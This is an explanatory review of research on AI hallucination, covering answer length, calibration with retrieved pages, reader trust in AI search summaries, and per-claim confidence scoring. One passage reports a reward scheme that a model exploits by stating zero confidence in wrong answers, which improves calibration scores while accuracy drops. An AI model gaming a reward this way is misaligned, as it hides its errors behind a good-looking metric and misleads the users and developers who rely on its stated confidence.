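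The gains did not carry over well to NQ-Open, a set based on questions that people had typed into Google, where no method scored better than a system that always abstained. Automatic grading understated the results because it marked some correct answers wrong for their wording, but correcting a sample of the grades did not produce a clear advantage.

### Whether a model must be wrong sometimes

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, object that every model will hallucinate, whatever its training rewards. Their main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, and so on down the lists, so every model is wrong at least once. Another proof asks the model whether a given computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can determine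 for all programs.

But these proofs require the model to answer. In the second, it can output only 0 or 1. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the Kalai paper, points out that models "can abstain when uncertain". A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but it would be useless for most purposes. So the two positions are compatible. No model can answer everything correctly, but a model can be wrong less often if its developers accept that it will answer fewer questions.

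A more practical difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who use a search engine don't state a confidence threshold. Someone curious about a museum might want the model's best guess when it is 60% confident, while someone asking about a drug dose would not, and the developer has to choose for both.

### Abstaining from part of an answer

A model that can't decide between two years for the opening of the Marley museum can reasonably answer "I don't know." That answer suits a summary of several claims less well. For long answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error. If an Overview makes 13 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 13 are true is $0.95^{13}$, or about 51%. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should withhold the whole summary, even though on average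 more than 12 of the 13 claims are true.

A better response would keep the sound claims and either omit the doubtful one or make it less specific. For example, "in the late 1980s" is true whether the museum opened in 1986 or 1987. The response could also report that the museum's Wikipedia page gives both years. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging and omitting details as ways to signal doubt, but their scoring rule covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

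## What longer answers and retrieved pages do to accuracy

Leaving a doubtful claim out of a summary also shortens it. If the claims a model adds to fill out an answer are less reliable than the ones it starts with, a short answer should have a larger share of correct claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*.

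The researchers asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. A language model then split each response into single claims and compared each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support a claim, the system rewrote it to make sense on its own and ran one Google search. A claim that failed both checks counted as an error. On a test set of 786 claims, this procedure agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% and 70% for two older methods.

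Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. It fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These are averages over whole responses, so they understate how unreliable the added claims are. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, and each longer biography repeats the claims of the shorter one, the second hundred words must be about 89.9% accurate to bring the average down to 92.2%. The last three hundred must be about 89.4% accurate. Precision would then drop early and hardly change afterward. Another measurement in the study fits this pattern, with precision of 97.1% for the first sentence of a biography, 92.0% for the second, and 90.8% for everything after the first.

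The checking method may exaggerate the decline. Its verdicts differed from people's on 11% of claims, which is a lot when the decline is four points. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details. One Wikipedia page and one search are less likely to confirm these, and the method counts true claims it can't confirm as errors.

### Three explanations

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all on biographies. One is that an error leads to more errors, because a false claim becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. To test this, they marked each claim in a response as right or wrong and measured how strongly errors were correlated. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart.

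They also falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The precision of each part was:

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The later claims were about as accurate after a false opening as after a true one. This is a mild test, though, because an actor's birthday has little bearing on which films they made. A wrong profession might cause more later errors, and so might a wrong answer that the model is then expected to justify.

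A second possible cause is the length of the text the model has already written. To test this, the researchers asked for a section of varying length on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. They graded only the career section. Its precision was 92.5% after a short section on early life and 92.3% after one of about 400 words. When the first section was about personal life, precision rose slightly as that section got longer.

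The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and moves on to less certain details. If so, it should be less accurate when it has to stay on one topic. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two, and combined the responses so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics. For early life and career, it was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one. They conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main cause of the decline.

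The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody can list what GPT-4o knows, and the checker's difficulty with obscure details would also lower the single-topic scores. One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the explanation very well. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly says he became a chief justice in 2009. The 100-word version dates his term from February 2010, so the model could produce a better date.

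### Evidence from other models

The study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and no one seems to have replicated it directly on a current model. Newer models can probably recall more facts and might run out of reliable ones later in an answer, but this is a guess. Two other studies test parts of the question.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 factual questions. The models answered each question alone and as part of a request for five facts on the same topic. Almost all of them did better when the question came alone. In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The request specified all five facts, so the models could not choose easier ones. But if the later questions tended to ask about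 more obscure details, that would explain part of the drop.

Errors also came in runs. A model's accuracy on the next fact fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. Obscure topics are a simpler explanation for this drop than one error causing another. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed articles, and a model that knows nothing about a topic will get all five facts wrong. Zhao and colleagues found little sign that one error leads to the next. Their figure is the better measure of this effect because they subtracted each response's own error rate before computing the correlation, so a difference between famous and obscure people could not produce it.

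*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with long outputs that a program can grade exactly, such as multiplying two matrices. Accuracy was higher near the start of an output than near the end.

To find out why, they used a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). Each correct letter depends only on the input, not on the model's earlier output. The researchers corrupted or corrected some of the model's earlier letters and had it rewrite a later one. Errors in the earlier output lowered later accuracy, and corrupting letters lowered it more than correcting them raised it. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it had appeared by about the 67th letter.

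So earlier errors did lead to later ones in this task. The result may differ from Zhao's because of the amount of error. Zhao and colleagues falsified one sentence in biographies of about 60 claims, whereas Amit and colleagues varied how much of the whole preceding output was wrong. A summary with one or two false claims is more like the biographies.

In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that wrote longer answers to legal questions were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This seems to reflect the models' ability rather than the length of their answers, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest average answers, about 990 words. Length is therefore a weak indicator of accuracy unless the answers being compared come from the same model.

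### How many errors to expect in an answer

A fall in precision from 94.5% to 90.5% may sound small, but a longer answer also has more claims that could be wrong. If an answer makes $n$ claims and each has a probability $p$ of being true, then

$$\text{expected errors} = n(1-p), \qquad P(\text{no errors}) = p^n$$

With Zhao's precision figures and invented claim counts of 10 and 50, the results are:

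| Claims | Precision | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 0.55 | 57% |
| 50 | 94.5% | 2.75 | 6% |
| 50 | 90.5% | 4.75 | 0.7% |

The middle row assumes that precision does not fall with length. Of the long answer's 4.2 extra errors, 2.2 come from making more claims and 2.0 from lower precision.

The formula for expected errors holds however the errors are related, but the formula for the chance of no errors assumes that claims are independent and equally likely to be true. A correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims raises the chance that a 50-claim answer has no errors only from 0.7% to about 1.1%. Differences between subjects matter much more. Suppose half of the answers are about famous people and have 99% precision, while the other half are about obscure people and have 82%. Average precision is still 90.5%, but about 30% of the 50-claim answers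 contain no errors, and nearly all of those are about famous people.

### The argument that errors compound with every token

A popular argument holds that language models can't be reliable over long outputs because every token is another chance to go wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it at New York University in September 2025. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from a slide:

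$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

Here $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The formula resembles sequence probability, which falls with length even when an answer is true, but $e$ is meant to be the chance of a real error. LeCun also says on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

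If $e$ is 1%, a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of being entirely correct, the same as the 50-claim biography above. So the formula can give a reasonable estimate of how often long answers are free of errors. The dispute is over what the formula implies about the rest of the answer.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

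The error rate is clearly not the same at every position. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue from earlier studies that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context or carry a fact or logical step that the model could get badly wrong. They call these key tokens and propose

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

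where $k$ is the number of key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate for the others, is close to zero. If $k$ grows more slowly than the text, reliability falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues did no new experiment, and their assumption about $k$ suits a long argument about a few facts better than a biography. In a biography, every new claim adds at least one key token. The chance that everything is right then still falls exponentially, but with the number of claims rather than the number of tokens.

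*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This could mean that the answer stays flawed, or that the error also makes later claims wrong. The answer usually does stay flawed, because a false birthday stays false unless the model corrects it. But it doesn't follow that the later claims are wrong, and in Zhao's experiment 91% of them were accurate.

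*Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in stories, many of them over 3,000 words long, and found that the number rose roughly in line with length. If errors kept producing more errors, the number should rise faster than that. A long answer is therefore likely to contain a mistake mainly because it makes many claims, and most of its later claims can still be correct.

### What retrieved pages change

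The model generated Zhao's biographies from memory. With retrieved pages, a model can copy a date instead of recalling it, and it can find more facts after using those it can recall reliably.

The quality of the retrieved pages makes a large difference to accuracy. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to use search and tested them on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned set of factual questions. The models got 35% to 42% of the questions right when they could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 70% to 85% with live web search.

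Better pages also limit how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 76% of the time, as the smallest one was with web search, can overstate its accuracy by at most 24 percentage points on average, while a model that is right 35% of the time can overstate it by up to 65.

A page can share many words with the query and still be irrelevant. Pages can contradict one another, and a single page can contradict itself, as the Wikipedia entry for the Marley museum did. Pages can also agree on something false, like the hot-dog championship Thomas Germain invented, and then comparing them would not reveal the error.

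A long answer can also include claims that its retrieved pages don't support. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) kept the retrieved pages fixed and varied how much the model wrote. Longer answers scored lower on grounding. The correlation was strongest (−0.56) on SQuAD v2, where a few words from the page are enough to answer, and was not statistically significant on the two other question sets. The wordier answers scored higher after a statistical adjustment for length, but the unadjusted scores better reflect what readers see. Each group had only 50 answers. In the trending-query audit, 11% of claims in AI Overviews lacked support, and unnecessary elaboration may account for some of them.

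### Confidence under noisy pages

Xuan and colleagues also measured what search does to a model's stated confidence when it is wrong. They used Qwen2.5-3B and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries:

| Setting | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 15.5% | 0.879 |
| Prompted to search | 34.3% | 0.901 |
| Trained to search | 43.1% | 0.948 |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model treats having searched as a reason for confidence. A search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, whereas code that the model writes and runs can fail with an error message. When the model could run code on competition mathematics, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.968 without the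 tool to 0.868 after training.

On Natural Questions, however, most of the increase in confidence came with the training that rewarded correct answers, not with search alone. Accuracy also rose by 28 points while confidence in wrong answers rose by only seven, so the table doesn't show that search made calibration worse overall. *TimeSeek* (2026) cites an earlier study that found better calibration with search on general questions. In its own forecasting tests, search consistently helped in sport and macroeconomics but was often neutral or harmful in politics, science and technology.

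Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, examined different kinds of bad pages. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving each model three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question and asking for an answer and a confidence figure. Average calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the retrieval method. The comparison had no condition without passages, so it does not show that retrieval caused the poor calibration.

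A controlled test gives better evidence. The researchers started with one passage that contained the correct answer and added two misleading or useless ones, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results for two of the models were:

| Added passages | What happened to confidence | What happened to calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a wrong answer | Stayed about the same | ECE rose the most, by 31.6% and 35.1% |
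| On the topic, but no help with the question | Rose | ECE rose |
| Irrelevant | Rose | ECE rose moderately |

With contradictory passages, the models made more mistakes but remained about as confident as before. Irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect, made the models more confident. They also made confidence less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, to a greater degree than on-topic passages did. A search engine that adds marginally relevant pages to be thorough might therefore make its model more confident without giving it better evidence.

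Mean token probability, another measure of confidence, was also too high. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B five retrieved passages for each Natural Questions query and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.318. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

### Whether the corrections worked

All three groups then trained their models to be better calibrated. Averaged over the models and question sets in each study's main test, ECE changed as follows:

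| Study | Measure of confidence | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Stated | 0.468 | 0.238 |
| Liu and colleagues | Stated | 0.405 | 0.296 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average token probability | 0.349 | 0.242 |

The models and questions differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Training helped in every study, but confidence was still wrong by 24 to 30 points on average. All the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the production models behind search summaries could behave differently.

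Xuan and colleagues found that a poorly chosen reward can produce good calibration in a useless way. One reward gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence $q$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

Under this reward, any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether right or wrong. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. On SimpleQA Verified, this reward cut the smallest model's ECE from 0.610 to 0.027, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%. The researchers' preferred reward always gives a right answer at least one point and a wrong answer at most zero. With that reward, the same model's ECE fell less, to 0.192, but its accuracy rose slightly, to 36.6%.

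Liu and colleagues trained their models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges each passage before it answers, following rules such as ignoring irrelevant passages. Putting the rules in the prompt, with no training, produced about half of the improvement in ECE. The rule that the model should fall back on what it learned in training when passages conflict seems unsuitable for a search engine. For recent news, that knowledge may be outdated, as it was when Copilot named Francis as the current pope.

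Zhang and colleagues penalised confident errors more than hesitant ones and also let the model abstain. The size of the reward for abstaining depended on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right. Their results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions work out as follows:

| Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told to abstain if unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
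| Trained with a reward for right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| Trained with fixed rewards for right, wrong and abstaining | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

The method removed two thirds of the original model's wrong answers and lost almost no right ones. It was more cautious than the fixed rewards but not clearly better, since right answers minus wrong ones comes to about 14 points for both. Its advantage was clearer on Qwen2.5-7B, the other model tested, where it averaged 20.9 points over three question sets, compared with 15.4.

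Another approach is to remove doubtful passages before the model sees them. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, kept only passages whose retrieval score passed a threshold, set so that about 90% of correct passages should pass. On one set of expert questions, the share of Llama 3's answers that passed an automatic consistency check rose from 53.0% to 59.5%. On a set of financial questions, it fell from 65.3% to 49.7%. The retriever often failed to find the right financial passage, so its scores were unreliable for choosing which passages to keep. For 39% of those questions, the filter left the model with no passages.

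## How well readers tell correct summaries from incorrect ones

Readers have to judge a search summary by its wording, its links, its place on the page and what they already know about the subject, because they can't see the model's token probabilities or the other answers it might have given. If the visible cues differed enough between right and wrong summaries, readers could catch many errors without help from the search engine.

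### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

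The researchers also recorded the models' confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia questions, it was P(True), the probability the model assigned to its answer being true.

The readers' estimates and the models' confidence are both predictions about the same answers, so ECE and AUROC can be computed for each. The calibration gap is the readers' ECE minus the model's. The discrimination gap is the model's AUROC minus the readers'. In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in the models' usual style:

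| Model | ECE: model / readers | Calibration gap | AUROC: model / readers | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 / 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 / 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 / 0.593 | 0.188 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' own confidence was a much better indicator of which answers were right, but their explanations mostly failed to convey their uncertainty.

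On the multiple-choice questions, readers were miscalibrated mainly because they were overconfident. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers picked questions that would spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the full set (51%) as on the selected questions (50%).

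Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of certainty, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

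Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word ones. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's actual confidence and so often misled people.

This is worrying because Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's biographies became slightly less accurate as they got longer. Readers might trust a long summary more even when its details are less accurate. However, the explanations in this experiment were much shorter than the average health Overview, and each supported a single answer.

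### Wording that matches the model's confidence

For all three models, participants were least confident when the explanation began "I am not sure" and most confident when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated how well people would judge answers if the wording matched the model's confidence.

They did this with the ratings they already had. For GPT-3.5, for example, they matched "not sure" to model confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to confidence between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" to anything higher. They then discarded every rating for which the participant had seen the wrong wording. The remaining ratings show roughly how people would respond to a model that expressed its doubts honestly:

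| Model | Readers' ECE: usual / matched wording | Readers' AUROC: usual / matched wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 / 0.150 | 0.589 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 / 0.225 | 0.602 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 / 0.111 | 0.593 / 0.689 |

Matched wording closed between one third and two thirds of the discrimination gap and reduced readers' calibration error for every model. With matched wording, readers were better calibrated on the trivia questions than the model's own confidence scores, which were too low.

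These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC averaged 0.649 and the ECE averaged 0.203 over all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than with the usual explanations. Another experiment, with 81 people and differently written explanations, gave similar results.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the hedge itself. The researchers had asked the models to explain why they were unsure, so the hedged versions often included reasons to doubt the answer. In one physics example, GPT-3.5's output began by expressing uncertainty that the answer was A and ended by giving D as the correct answer.

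Participants' own answers did not improve when they judged the model's answers more accurately. After rating the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve their choices, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right. People using a search engine can at least check other sources when they doubt an answer.

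The study used models that are now old, questions with a single short answer, and only 39 to 60 participants per experiment. The results are good evidence that people respond sensibly to hedges, but they give only a rough idea of how well people judge a current AI Overview.

### Citations

Readers can also use links as a cue. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how links affect trust by building a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

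Some participants saw citations that were the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. All citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see a web address only by moving the mouse over its number.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

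Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence is weak. Their estimated increase of 0.13 is the difference between two estimates that each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every result look more certain than it is. The safer conclusion is that citations raise trust a little, and irrelevant ones raise it less, if at all.

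Participants moved the mouse over a citation for about 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. This is a correlation, so people may have checked because they already had doubts, or an irrelevant address may have made them doubtful. People who had checked a random citation did not rate later answers lower.

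### Placement on the page

Most people read an Overview first because of its position on the results page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Most of the pages included a summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary also appeared in the 12 results on the page.

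The one-sided summaries moved opinions by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a page with the same results but no summary. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, though the difference was clearly significant only for summaries of harms. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or how much they trusted the summary.

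The participants could not click on the results, and the experiment measured opinions rather than errors, but it shows that a summary can change what people think even when evidence for the other side is on the same page.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared what people said about AI summaries with how the summaries affected them. The researchers asked 278 people to consider buying four Amazon products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and after reading four of the reviews. Half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers edited the summaries to be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted the reviews.

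The summary moved attitudes toward its view by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This is encouraging for search because it suggests people will correct a first impression if they go on to read the sources.

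Participants were sceptical of the summaries. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews only 16% of the time, although the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues say this suggests that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

Another possible explanation is that people accepted the summary only because the reviews confirmed it. Suppose someone reads a positive summary and raises their rating by two points, then reads four positive reviews and leaves it there. By the study's measure, the summary had all the influence, but the person could reasonably call the reviews more helpful. The rankings are also relative, so a summary ranked last was not necessarily unhelpful. The comparison was exploratory, and a product has no correct rating that could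 show whether the influence was harmful.

### Tone, trust and the decision to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with answers from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer named a mosquito. Participants could check the answers by questioning the chatbot further, clicking a web search button or using any other source, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

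Whether people checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the question or the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for all six questions and 63 opened none. Participants were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong, but they checked more often when they expected a question to be hard for a chatbot.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to prior trust, but they asked about trust after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in two mistakes might have reported less trust as a result, which could explain part of the link between trust and performance.

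The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone. One version answered plainly, while a warmer version began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warmer version, though the statistical evidence was only moderate (p = 0.03). Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked or on how many questions they got right. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them disliked it.

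This experiment tested only a warm tone, which is different from an assured one. The closest evidence on assurance comes from Hosking and colleagues, who found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive answers.

Participants caught some errors. After adjusting for trust and other factors, the odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. People who knew more about how chatbots work did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

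Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, possibly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. One question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. A participant who checked that page would have found that it seemed to confirm the chatbot's error.

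Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more tools. The difference between participants may reflect skill rather than the value of asking a second chatbot.

Coaching people to check may not help much either. In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people used a search page to answer a health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Some saw an AI overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer, and some of these people also had a chatbot that taught them how to compare sources but would not answer the question. The chatbot did not significantly increase the number of correct answers or the amount of searching, partly because talking to it took time away from the search results.

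### What people do on Google's results pages

In all of these experiments, people knew that researchers were studying them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) instead used browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, these adults made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

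| What happened next | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | none to click |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Chapekis and colleagues found fewer clicks and more ended sessions on pages with an Overview, even after adjusting for people's clicking habits, the length of the query and whether it was a question. The data are observational, so they can't show that the Overviews caused the difference. Google may show Overviews for questions that a sentence or two can answer, and people might have clicked less on those pages even without an Overview.

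The 1% figure may also be a little low. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links, which were all that a desktop page highlighted at the time. They collected the results pages again in April, so some Overviews or links may have differed from what people saw in March.

Even so, the contrast with the chatbot experiment is large, since 82 of the 199 people in that experiment opened a web page for every question. But they were in a paid study, the questions were obscure, and each one came with a search button. Someone who wants to know when a museum opened has much less reason to check.

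Readers who did not click a link did not necessarily believe the Overview. They may have already known the answer and wanted only to confirm it, ignored the Overview, or doubted it and asked someone else. Even on pages without an Overview, 85% of visits did not lead to a click on a result. The browsing records show that people seldom use the cited links to check an Overview, but not how many would have noticed an error.

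## Estimating confidence for each claim in a long answer

Readers seldom open the links under a summary, so a warning about a doubtful claim needs to appear in the summary itself and show which claim it applies to. A single score for the whole summary can't identify the doubtful claim. Suppose a summary makes ten claims, nine true and one false. If the score estimates the share of true claims, the ideal score is 0.9, but the reader doesn't know which claim to doubt. If the score estimates the chance that the whole summary is true, the ideal score is zero, and the reader has reason to distrust the nine true claims too.

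A whole-answer score can also hide poor calibration. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested one confidence method on biographies written by Llama 3 8B. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.056 when the researchers averaged the scores over each biography, but 0.100 when they measured it on individual claims. Averaging lets a score that is too high for one claim cancel a score that is too low for another.

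Methods that score single claims follow much the same procedure, which *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) divides into stages. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "It opened in 1987" becomes "The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987". A scoring method then rates each claim from 0 to 1. The system can average these scores or use them to decide whether to keep, hedge or delete each claim. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the scores.

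### Counting support across repeated answers

Semantic confidence measures how often a model's sampled answers agree, and it works best when there is one answer to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, extended the idea to long text. The model answers the same question several more times, and a small classifier judges whether each new version supports or contradicts each sentence of the original. A variant called LUQ-Atomic does this for claims. If there are $m$ extra versions, the confidence in claim $c$ is

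$$\text{conf}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{d_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the classifier's score for "version $j$ supports the claim" and $d_j$ is its score for "version $j$ contradicts it".

*Atomic Calibration* uses simpler counts. One formula divides the number of versions that support the claim by the total number of versions. Another ignores versions that don't mention the claim, and divides the number that support it by the number that support or contradict it.

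Suppose a model writes this summary: "The Bob Marley Museum is in the singer's former home in Kingston. It opened in 1987. Marley, who was born in the city, died in 1981." It makes five claims. The system samples ten more versions and gets these invented counts:

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Silent | Share of all versions | Share of versions that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is in Kingston | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
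| It is in Marley's former home | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| It opened in 1987 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Marley was born in Kingston | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Marley died in 1981 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

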